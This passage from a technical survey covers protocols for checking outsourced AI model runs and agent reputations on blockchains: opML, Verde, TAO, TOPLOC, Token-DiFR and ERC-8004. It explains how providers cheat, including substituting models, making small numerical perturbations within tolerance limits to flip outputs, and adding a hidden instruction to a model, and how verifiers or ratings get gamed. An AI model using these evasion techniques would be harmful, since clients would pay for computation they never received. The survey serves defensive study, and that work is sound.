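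Real verifiers may do better than this model predicts. Mamageishvili and Felten expect some to check on principle or to protect their reputation. *Fortytwo* (2025), a vendor's paper, calls opML's penalties effective in practice because one service had processed millions of model runs without a successful attack. But the service's record would look the same if nobody had re-run the results.

### Paying for attention

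Truebit sometimes orders a provider to submit a wrong answer, pays it for doing so, and gives a large prize to whoever finds the error. It plants these errors because a bounty works only if verifiers expect to find some. Teutsch and Reitwießner also consider paying people to check, but a verifier can take the money and approve everything.

Under Mamageishvili and Felten's condition, the rate of planted errors must exceed C/(R + L). With R = 16 and L = 4, the contract would have to corrupt more than 40% of jobs. If it planted an error in one job in a thousand, the prize would have to be about $8,000. Either way, prize money per job must average close to the cost of a full check. Large prizes also attract people who want to win without checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner call this the system's Achilles' heel. Planted errors must look random to every verifier, and the provider must have no reason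 to reveal that its error was planted.

Conway and colleagues use an attention challenge instead. The provider first publishes a hash of its account address and the result. Each verifier hashes its own address with the result it has computed, and if the hash falls below a threshold, it must respond on the blockchain. A verifier that has not done the computation cannot tell whether it has to respond. If it fails to respond when required, it loses a penalty G. With p_t as the probability of having to respond, checking pays when

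p_t·G > C.

If a check costs $8 and the chance of having to respond is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $80. Conway and colleagues estimate that the scheme adds $0.002 to a model run costing $0.001.

The result must be hard to guess. A hash does not hide a score between 0 and 100, so a lazy verifier could work out the score and respond correctly. The provider would have to commit to the raw answers instead.

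A bigger problem is that if the scheme deters all cheating, verifiers never earn a reward but still pay C for every job. They will leave unless someone pays them. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies such payments and finds that an operator can run the computation once and collect under several identities, so ten paid verifiers may amount to one independent check. The number of independent checks the money buys depends on the cost of an extra identity.

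### Random samples

A protocol can also audit randomly chosen jobs and pay for the audits out of client fees. *TAO* combines these audits with voluntary challenges, where the reward must exceed the cost that the challenger bears. Audits deter cheating if they reach the threshold from the first section and the fee covers the auditor's work even when the auditor finds nothing. *OVIG* (2026), which checks how a provider trained a model, has a committee examine random intervals of the training run. The committee's fee must at least cover its costs, and a provider that fails the check must lose at least as much as the fee.

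Checking only part of a job saves far more. Re-running 20 of the 1,000 chemistry questions costs about $0.16 instead of $8. If the provider raised a score from 61 to 74 by altering 130 answers, a random sample of 20 would include at least one altered answer about 94% of the time. If it altered only 10, the sample would include one only about 18% of the time. A sample this small would usually miss small frauds, which matters if a client pays for a model that beats another by one point.

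An auditor paid a fixed fee can skip the re-run and report that everything matched. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes verifiers commit to their own computation before they learn which parts they will have to show. Each verifier recomputes the model's hidden states, the long lists of intermediate numbers it produces as it works, and publishes their Merkle root before receiving the provider's version. Once the roots are in, a random draw that anyone can check picks some positions. The verifier reveals its numbers at those positions, with proof that they belong to its root, and the contract compares them with the provider's, allowing for small numerical differences. A verifier that did no work has no matching numbers to reveal and loses its stake.

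The number of positions to check depends on how much of the data is wrong. If a fraction a of the numbers is wrong, k random draws miss all the wrong ones with probability (1 − a)^k. For a = 10%, about 70 draws bring that probability below one in a thousand.

The rule shows that a verifier had the right numbers but not that it computed them, since the provider could have sent them to it privately. An earlier proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), guarded against such sharing by having each party mix its own secret into its record of the computation.

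Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because the verifier already has the finished text. A model normally writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but a verifier can process all of them in a single pass. Wang and colleagues measured this on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. Generating the answer took 1,278 milliseconds and verifying it took 33, or 2.6% as long. The paper's text gives 0.78%, which doesn't match its timings. Each verification cost about $0.004 in blockchain fees, which is 40% of the median x402 payment. In tests with planted attacks, including a compressed model and a lazy verifier, the system caught each type more than 99.8% of the time.

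VeriLLM makes a stronger honesty assumption than opML because it needs an honest majority among all registered verifiers. It assigns each job to a small random committee. If dishonest operators control 30% of a large pool, they will have a majority on about 16% of five-member committees. A provider that a committee wrongly rejects can appeal to a larger one. If the appeal succeeds, the members who voted against the provider lose their stakes, and if it fails, the provider pays for the second round. This does not help a client when a dishonest committee majority accepts a false result. For that case, VeriLLM relies on an honest verifier to submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error, which is slow. Where anyone can register more verifiers, the honest majority is protected only by the stake each account requires.

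### Attacks on the challenge process

Someone can challenge correct work to annoy a competitor or delay its payment. The usual defence is to take the deposit of a challenger who loses. The deposit has to cover the provider's costs in the dispute, including recomputing the states and answering in each round, and has to exceed what the challenger gains from the delay.

A rich attacker may accept those losses. If disputes run one after another, each taking up to T_d, then m − 1 malicious verifiers can delay a correct result by up to (m − 1)·T_d beyond the computation time. If each dispute takes a day, a hundred accounts could delay payment by a hundred days. Newer protocols run disputes in parallel. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) starts with a few disputes and roughly doubles the number each round. Starting from one, it could handle 1,023 challengers in ten rounds. The honest party uses the deposits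 it wins in one round to fund the next, so its own deposit does not have to grow with the number of attackers.

A cheat that expects to be exposed can also challenge its own false result from a second account, let that account win and collect the reward. With a stake of S = $20 and a reward of R = $16, this cuts its loss from $20 to $4. The contract can counter this by destroying more of the stake, but that also lowers the reward for honest challengers. If it destroys half, R falls to $10 and the equilibrium cheating rate rises from 40% to 57%. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) finds that rewarding several challengers eases this conflict, since an honest challenger can still earn something if the cheat's second account challenges first.

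A cheating provider can also bribe the challenger to stay silent. In the chemistry example, exposure turns the provider's $10 gain into a $20 loss, a difference of $30, while the challenger earns $16. Any bribe between $16 and $30 therefore leaves both better off. Open entry is the main protection, because a second challenger can also demand a bribe, and two bribes of $16 already cost the provider more than exposure. This protection works only if a second person has actually checked the work.

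The attacker can instead bribe the people who decide which transactions enter the blockchain. Every move in a dispute is a transaction with a deadline, so an honest challenger loses by default if the attacker keeps their moves out for long enough. Truebit and opML both assume that this does not happen. The practical defence is to set long deadlines, because the attacker has to keep the moves out the whole time. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major rollups allow roughly seven days for this reason, and *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives the same typical window for opML. A provider may be willing to wait a week for $10, but an agent that buys a one-cent price quote to make a trade has to act on it while someone could still overturn the result.

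Finally, a deposit that deters frivolous challenges can also shut out honest ones. If challengers must match the provider's stake, disputing the $10 test takes at least $20. Small challengers can pool their money, but they must then trust whoever manages the pool. A client can also order one of *EigenAI*'s light audits before risking a deposit on a full challenge.

A full challenge there goes to a committee instead of a halving game. At least two-thirds of the members must agree on whether the provider's output matches theirs byte for byte. The protocol splits a guilty provider's stake between the challenger and the committee, which gives the committee a reason to convict. TAO removes this incentive by paying committee members a fixed fee whatever they decide.

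### Which jobs can be replayed

The halving game works only if two honest runs produce identical states at every step. Otherwise their hashes differ at the first tiny discrepancy, and, as Akbari Nodehi and colleagues warn, the protocol mistakes an honest difference for fraud. Conway and colleagues fix the starting value of the random number generator and use arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine, at a small cost in accuracy. (Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can differ between chips, a problem for the next section.)

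A challenger also needs every input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of a bet that depends on the news. A headline fits on a blockchain, but an image is too large and has to be available somewhere else. Making the inputs available to any challenger reduces privacy, because repeating the full computation can reveal the client's prompts and the model's intermediate states.

The chemistry test can meet these conditions. The model's weights, the questions, the random seed and the scoring script can all be public, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the run. Suppose the client instead asks an agent to search the web for recent reaction yields and have a closed commercial model judge which are reliable. A page may change between the agent's visit and the challenger's, and a search engine may rank its results differently. Only the model's owner has the weights, so a challenger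 cannot compute the intermediate states and the contract cannot execute the disputed step. The owner may also have updated the model, and even the same version can answer the same prompt differently. A different answer therefore does not show that the provider cheated.

The provider could record every outside response and commit to the records as inputs. A challenger could then replay the rest of the program and prove, for example, that the program had averaged the yields incorrectly. But someone has to vouch for the recorded responses. The website or the model's owner could sign them, as in the previous section, or an oracle, a service that brings outside data to a contract, could confirm where they came from. Neither method shows that a yield is correct, and challengers still couldn't contest the closed model's judgement, which is most of what the client paid for, because the dispute would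 treat it as a fixed input.

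## Re-running a model's computation (Verde and TAO)

Two honest operators can run the same model on the same question, with the same random seed, and get different numbers. Computers usually do a model's arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101.

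Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of up to thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum among many threads, which add their shares in parallel, and then combines the partial results. The grouping depends on the chip's design and its software, so two types of GPU round differently. Results can also vary between runs on the same GPU. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the GPU groups its sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing in 2025 that changes in batch size are the main cause of this variation between runs. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, although the model always output its most probable token.

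*EigenAI* compared two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, and found that the logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token) differed by about one part in ten million. A difference this small changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied, though after one different token the rest of the answer can differ too. But any difference changes a hash, and none of the hashes from the two chips matched.

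A halving game would therefore treat the difference as fraud. The contract would run the first disputed operation in its own order of addition and slash whoever had used a different order. In the formulas of the first section, the false-alarm rate f would be nearly as high as the detection rate q, so no checking rate would make honesty more profitable than cheating. A protocol can avoid this by making every machine add in the same order, or by accepting small differences.

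### Finding the first disagreement

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes every machine add in the same order. The client gives one job to two or more providers, called trainers in the paper because its main example is training a model, though the method also works for running one. If their results have the same hash, the client accepts the result. Otherwise, a referee works out who is wrong, using a much weaker computer that may be the client's own.

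Suppose two trainers adapt an open model to the client's chemistry data and return different weights. The training takes 8,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

1. Each trainer has saved a checkpoint, a copy of the training state, every 400 steps, and sends the referee the 20 hashes. They match up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then repeat the 20 disputed steps with a checkpoint after each one. They agree after step 2,517 and differ after step 2,518.
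3. A training step consists of operators, such as matrix multiplications, in a fixed order. Each trainer sends one hash per operator, covering its type, its connections, its inputs and its outputs. The referee finds the first operator whose hashes differ.
4. The trainers reveal their records of that operator. If the records describe different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the client's model. If the inputs differ, the referee checks which version matches the data that both trainers had already accepted. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes the operator and rejects any trainer whose output doesn't match.

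A trainer cannot invent a new list of operators in the third step, because each checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of the operator hashes for the step before it.

With 20 checkpoints per round, the trainers repeat about 5% of the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 per round, the trainers repeat about 1%, but the checkpoints take up a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

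If at least one trainer is honest, the referee accepts the honest result. If they all cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's false result.

### Adding in a fixed order

All of this requires honest trainers to get identical numbers. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps to ensure this. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the GPU compute different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one at a time, in the same order on every machine. It also controls the order of operations inside functions such as exponentials.

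This wastes some of the GPU's capacity, because threads can no longer share a sum. The researchers measured the extra time against PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, with Nvidia's optimised routines:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
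| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

On the 40 GB A100, DistilBERT has a higher overhead than Llama-1B because the smaller model leaves more of the GPU idle. Llama-1B's overhead is far higher on the T4, which has less memory and moves data more slowly. The paper's introduction puts the overhead for large matrix multiplications below 30%, but its benchmarks show about 35% on the T4 and 60% to 70% on the RTX 3090.

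A provider that doesn't know which jobs someone will re-run has to use RepOps for all of them. If the $8 cost of the chemistry test were all computing time, a 98% overhead would raise it to $15.84, above the $10 price even without any checking. Giving the job to two trainers would double that to $31.68. RepOps also works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, while commercial services often use 16-bit or smaller numbers and spread large models over several GPUs. Arun and colleagues also haven't built a referee that runs as a smart contract, which would be difficult on Ethereum because its virtual machine has no floating-point arithmetic.

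### The same chip for everyone

Several systems from 2026 avoid most of this overhead by not trying to reproduce results across different chips. In *EigenAI*, the provider and everyone who checks its work must use the same type of GPU, with the same driver and software versions. The company that developed the system ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two H100 machines. It reports that all 10,000 runs matched to the last bit and that its matrix routines ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of Nvidia's own. During testing, faulty memory in one machine caused mismatches until the developers turned on error correction, so an honest provider with bad hardware could appear to be cheating.

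Ordinary software for serving models is also moving towards reproducible results. *Vosti* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek among the systems with modes in which batch size no longer affects the result. Such modes normally need new GPU routines. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in fixed-size groups, and goes back to correct any token that differs. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers. *Vosti* tries to avoid this recomputation by verifying the serving software before it runs.

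But its guarantee covers only a fixed deployment, and *BlockLock* (2026) counts each type of GPU as a separate deployment. A marketplace that relied on exact matches would therefore have to divide its verifiers into pools by hardware. A provider with a gaming card could not check work done on an H100, and a pool for an unusual chip might hold only a few verifiers, all owned by one operator.

### Accepting small differences

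*TAO* lets honest parties use different GPUs and sets a limit on how far their results may differ. Before any jobs run, the model's owner commits to its weights and its list of operators. If a challenger disputes a result, the provider splits the list into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the limit. They repeat this with the chosen slice until one operator remains. For the language model BERT-large, this took about 11 rounds with two slices per round, or about three rounds with at least twelve.

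The protocol has two kinds of limit. The theoretical limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n terms added in sequence, the rounding error is at most

γ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers. With 4,096 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.024. That worst case would need every rounding to err in the same direction. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the error stays below about 0.0015 with at least 99.9% probability. TAO uses this narrower, probabilistic limit.

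TAO calculates the limit on rounding error separately for each operator, because a worst-case error carried through thousands of operators would grow too large to rule out any result. A dispute therefore has to narrow down to one operator before the limit is useful.

To set the empirical limit, the researchers ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and recorded how much each operator's output differed between every pair of GPUs. They summarised the differences by percentile, took the largest value seen at each percentile, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. For BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical errors.

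If the provider's output for the last operator breaks the theoretical limit, the challenger can prove the fault without a vote. If the output is within that limit but outside the measured one, a committee re-runs the operator and decides by majority. Committee members need little computing power, but most of them must be honest.

Tracking the work adds almost no time, since the settings TAO requires slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%. Posting a result uses about 226,000 units of gas, and a full dispute uses about 2 million. During a dispute, the challenger does 0.4 to 1.2 times the computation of one pass through the model, in addition to the run that revealed the problem. The measured limits produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

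A chip or software version that was not part of the measurements may produce rounding differences that exceed the existing limits, and an honest provider would then face a dispute. The researchers suggest approving hardware and software in advance and updating the limits for new chips or software versions.

### How much a cheat can change

Substituting a smaller model usually changes the numbers far too much to pass. A cheat who knows the limits can try to stay within them by running the right model but adding a tiny error to the output of many operators, choosing the errors so that together they push the model towards a different token.

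The researchers simulated this attack, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, the input and the limits. For each input they chose five wrong answers at random, ranging from ones the model rated fairly close to its own choice to ones it rated much lower. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, given as a range where it differed between these five groups of answers.

| Limit the attacker had to respect | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B |
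|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured, at one to three times the recorded differences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are less reassuring for close decisions. On Qwen3-8B, even the nearest group of wrong tokens started about 18 logits behind the model's choice on average. The failed attacks narrowed the gap by about 0.8 logits at the recorded differences, and by about 2 at TAO's margin of three times those differences. With a gap of 2 logits, the model's first choice is about seven times as likely as the other token. If the attack works as well on close rivals, a provider could reverse many close decisions.

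In the chemistry test, an operator could try to raise a model's score by nudging its outputs only on questions it nearly answers correctly. *TAO*'s incentive analysis assumes that such targeted manipulation costs far more than the job pays. That is plausible for a $10 fee, but less so if a false score is worth $100 to the operator. The paper also suggests fixing a tie-break rule in advance, so that a provider cannot choose between nearly tied answers. Depending on the rule, the model would then sometimes have to give the answer to which it assigns a slightly lower probability.

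### Detecting a substituted model

Most clients are more likely to meet a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model or lower precision than one that plans such an attack. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers whose distribution did not fit the original weights. Some of these mismatches may have been configuration mistakes, but the client gets the wrong model either way. Checking the model's internal numbers can reveal the substitution.

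*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a small part of the list of numbers that a model computes just before it chooses a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full list has 4,096 numbers. The provider keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large numbers least. It encodes their values and positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier feeds the finished text through the promised model in a single pass, the shortcut that VeriLLM also uses, and compares its numbers with the provider's.

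A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs that used another model had at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. TOPLOC also caught every provider that used 16-bit numbers when the client had ordered 32-bit ones. In all these tests, it never rejected an honest run or accepted a dishonest one.

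TOPLOC also takes little compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking it took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC in a training run that relied on untrusted machines, and reports that checks were up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

Ong and colleagues found 8-bit numbers much harder to tell from 16-bit ones, and the check may distinguish the two only when both sides use the same hardware and software. Slightly retrained models are also hard to detect. A client could search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check, which would be worth doing in a market that pays out slashed stakes.

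TOPLOC has a larger gap because its records show that the promised model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider can answer the chemistry questions with a small model, run the answers through the large model once, and submit genuine records. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would still have to pay for running the correct model once. But they also report that processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so the provider would still save money.

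Token-DiFR checks the provider's choice of tokens. When a model picks tokens at random, the software can add a random number to each token's logit and take the highest total. If the client sets the random seed, the verifier can repeat the draw. In the tests, honest providers and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was behind its own. If the verifier's first choice has a total of 8.31, rounding can explain a provider's token with 8.30, but probably not one with 5.0. The client has to choose the seed because a provider could otherwise try many seeds and keep the one with the best score.

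One token is weak evidence, so the verifier averages over many. Three hundred tokens were enough to distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the full version almost perfectly. Detecting compression of only the model's stored context to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Re-running 20 of the chemistry questions, with 128 tokens per answer, would provide 2,560 tokens. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier pays around a cent at a few dollars per million tokens.

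Token-DiFR is less reliable when honest providers' setups vary. With a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, the standard version could not reliably detect a small change in how randomly Qwen3-30B-A3B chose its tokens, though it could when both sides used the same setup. A second version compares compressed internal numbers, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but, like TOPLOC, it cannot rule out that another model wrote the text.

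### Who can check, and what a match means

All of these checks fail if the provider controls everyone who re-runs the job. Two trainers with the same owner can return the same false result, in which case Verde never opens a dispute. If one operator controls 30% of a large pool and the client picks two trainers at random, both will belong to that operator 9% of the time. Adding a third trainer lowers the chance that all of them belong to that operator to 2.7%, but raises the cost by half. Arun and colleagues also warn that nominally separate trainers may use the same data centre and suffer the same faults.

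The verifier also needs the model's weights, so for a closed model only the owner or someone it authorises can repeat the computation. Outsiders can compare a service's answers with samples from a source they trust, as Gao and colleagues did, or collect many one-token answers to an everyday question, as in *One Token Is Enough*. Both methods test the service in general, not the answers in a particular job. A client that buys a finished experiment from an agent may not be able to query the underlying model.

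The verifier also needs the client's prompts, which may be private. In *EigenAI*, the provider publishes them encrypted, and verifiers can decrypt them only inside secure hardware that has proved which program it is running. This protects the prompts, but the check again depends on secure hardware, which is vulnerable to anyone with physical access.

A successful re-run shows that the agreed program produced this output from this input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes this from whether the program does what the user intended and whether its data are accurate. If the scoring script for the chemistry test marks any answer containing the letter B as correct, every honest machine will reproduce the same inflated score, bit for bit if it uses RepOps. Checking the script before the job begins would help more than a second run.

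## A public registry of agents and their checks (ERC-8004)

A re-run helps later clients only if they can find out that it happened, who did it and what the result was. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, describes an interface that different programs can share. The first ERC-8004 contracts went live on 29 January 2026, but in May the blockchain infrastructure company Quicknode (2026) still listed the standard as a draft. The standard defines three registries, and each blockchain is meant to have one shared copy of each.

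The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token held by the agent's owner. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. According to the specification on Ethereum's standards site, the registry can tie this file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised services work. Owners can transfer the token, so a provider could sell an agent with its good record, and the buyer could use that record to commit one profitable fraud.

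Clients rate agents in the reputation registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed contract accepts a number from any account except the agent's owner and authorised operators. The reviewer can label the number with two tags and link to a file with details, such as proof of payment. An earlier version of the specification limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer, but the deployed contract does neither.

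The validation registry is for checks of the work itself.

### One validation, step by step

Suppose the provider of the $10 chemistry test wants someone to confirm its score.

1. The provider publishes a file with everything a validator needs: the model's version, the 1,000 questions, the random seed, the raw answers, the scoring script and the score.
2. It sends the registry a request containing the validator's account, its own agent number, a link to the file and, as a commitment, the file's hash.
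3. The validator sees the request on the blockchain, downloads the file, compares the hashes and checks the work. It may re-run the answers, verify a zero-knowledge proof, rely on secure hardware or simply give its opinion.
4. The validator sends back the request's hash and a verdict. The specification uses a scale from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed), while Xiong and colleagues describe a plain 0 or 1. The validator can add a tag and a link to its evidence, with a hash of that evidence. The contract accepts a response only from the validator that the request named.

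Other contracts can read the verdict, so an escrow contract could release the $10 if the verdict is a pass. The hashes stay on the blockchain permanently, and a provider cannot delete a request that went badly.

### A verdict without a method

The contract stores the request's hash, the agent, the validator, the verdict, the tag and the time of the last update. None of this shows how the validator reached its verdict. One validator might re-run all 1,000 answers on the right hardware while another runs a script that returns 100 for everything, and both could record a verdict of 100. A tag can name a method, but the validator writes the tag, and the link to evidence is optional.

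A validator can also answer the same request again, such as to replace a provisional verdict with a final one. The contract returns only the current verdict, so a client has to search the blockchain's older entries to discover that a score of 100 was previously 0. The registry's summary function can be misleading because it averages all verdicts on an agent unless the client specifies which validators to count. For example, ten scores of 100 from the provider's friends and one score of 0 from an honest validator average 91.

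The bigger weakness is that only the agent's owner or operator can request validation, and the requester chooses the validator. In the chemistry test, the provider would choose its own validator, which could be a second account it controls. The specification leaves validators' pay, stakes and slashing to other protocols, so the registry does not penalise a validator that approves everything. The provider can also submit only its good jobs, or ask the validator for a private verdict before making a public request. To prevent this, the client would have to name the validator in the order and use an escrow contract that accepts only that validator's verdict.

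### Many validators behind one address (ERC-8294)

*ERC-8294*, a 2026 proposal by the Pocket Network VNI Group and co-authors, keeps the validation registry as it is but lets the named validator be a network. The validator's address then belongs to a contract that selects several validators for each request. A policy sets how many validators the contract must select, how many distinct operators must run them, how many must respond, the deadline, and how to combine their verdicts. A network with too few operators must refuse the request.

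For the chemistry test, the policy might require seven validators from at least five operators, with at least three responses within a day. Each validator signs its verdict together with hashes of the request and of its evidence. The network publishes the signed verdicts in one file and writes the combined verdict to the registry. A client can use the same software to check signatures from any network.

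The signatures prove that these validators gave these verdicts, but not that the network selected the validators fairly. The proposal allows different kinds of evidence about the selection, from the network's own assurance to a cryptographic proof, and a draft function would let a network declare which it offers. A contributor has also suggested that networks state whether they re-run work, attest to it or judge it, which would tell clients something about how a verdict was reached.

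A dishonest network could also leave out verdicts. Suppose three of the seven validators return a pass on the chemistry test and four return a fail. If the network publishes only the three passes, every signature is valid, the minimum number of responses is met, and the registry records a pass. In the public discussion, a contributor concedes that the first version cannot detect this. One suggested remedy is to select validators using the request's hash, so that anyone can compute who should have responded. Another is for validators to publish their verdicts, or commitments to them, before the network compiles its file. A missing verdict would then be visible, though it could still mean that the validator was offline.

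The minimum number of operators is only as reliable as the network's method of telling operators apart. The provider still makes the request and chooses the network. In August 2026, the proposal was waiting for Ethereum's editors to accept it as a draft.

### What people have registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and measured the transaction fees. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

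| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
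| Rated agents left with no rating if these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row counts agents whose files declare a service. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the researchers did not test whether they respond, so the share of working agents may be even lower. The strict definition of a valid file makes little difference, since including services declared in non-standard files raises the figure for Base only to 15.9%.

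Many registrations are placeholders. More than half of the agents on Ethereum and over a third of those on Base have no link to a registration file. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. Bulk registration can be innocent, because some platforms register agents for their users. One account associated with Nookplot, a platform discussed later, received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

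The descriptions are repetitive too. Xiong and colleagues found 98,702 usable descriptions but only 14,530 distinct texts. Two-thirds of the agents with usable descriptions advertise trading or related financial services. Agents for data, research and analytics make up only 7.3% of those with usable descriptions on Base, 2.7% on Ethereum and 0.2% on BNB Smart Chain, so a client who wants a chemistry experiment would have few agents to choose from.

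### What a rating is worth

The reputation registry does not require reviewers to have bought anything, and almost no ratings come with evidence of a purchase. Xiong and colleagues also looked for purchases that reviewers had not mentioned. They found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone with the kind of payment x402 uses for USDC, a digital dollar. The others may still have been customers, since they could have paid from a different account or by another method.

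Changing a score takes very little. The contract's summary function returns the mean of the selected ratings. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, one new rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

moves the mean to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero, and the contract would accept it, because the limit is 10³⁸ in either direction.

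Restricting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 rules out this attack but not a slower one. To raise the mean to τ, an attacker then needs

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings and a mean of 85 reaches 90 with two more. The median agent on each chain needs only one, so the attack costs a single transaction fee. On Base, the median agent with traceable x402 income had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the attack. That shows how cheap manipulation is, but not how much an attacker would earn from it.

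Clients need not use the plain mean of all ratings. According to the specification, this mean is open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed function requires the caller to list which reviewers to count. A median would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the score, but it would not help if one group wrote most of the ratings. Even without an attack, the mean may be meaningless, because the same field holds scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenues in dollars.

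### How the study flagged reviewers

A new account needs some of the chain's currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's own first funder, and so on. They counted reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as one group. They also combined evidence across chains, so a shared funder on one chain could link two reviewers on another.

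This method can flag unrelated people. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange may have the same funder. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges usually pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. A platform that gives its customers their first coins would also make them look like one group. The paper calls the groups candidates and gives no error rate. Calculating one would require knowing which reviewers are independent.

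The method can also miss real Sybil groups, because an operator can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. The funding rule excludes such contracts, so the researchers found this group by tracing who had operated the contract.

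Reviewers' behaviour supports the flags most clearly on BNB Smart Chain. Twenty reviewers linked to one funder wrote 21,863 ratings there, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. Even if many other flags are wrong, most of that chain's ratings appear to come from one automated source. The 73.5% figure for Ethereum deserves more caution, because flagged reviewers there wrote less than half of the ratings and the group the paper examines in detail has only nine members.

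Ratings from accounts under common control can still be accurate. A monitoring service, for example, might use several accounts to report honest measurements. For agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or task, and that the registry cap the influence of each funding group. The payment requirement would not stop a provider from buying its own services. The cap would limit Sybil groups that share a funder, but it would also put unrelated customers of the same exchange under a single cap.

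### The missing third registry

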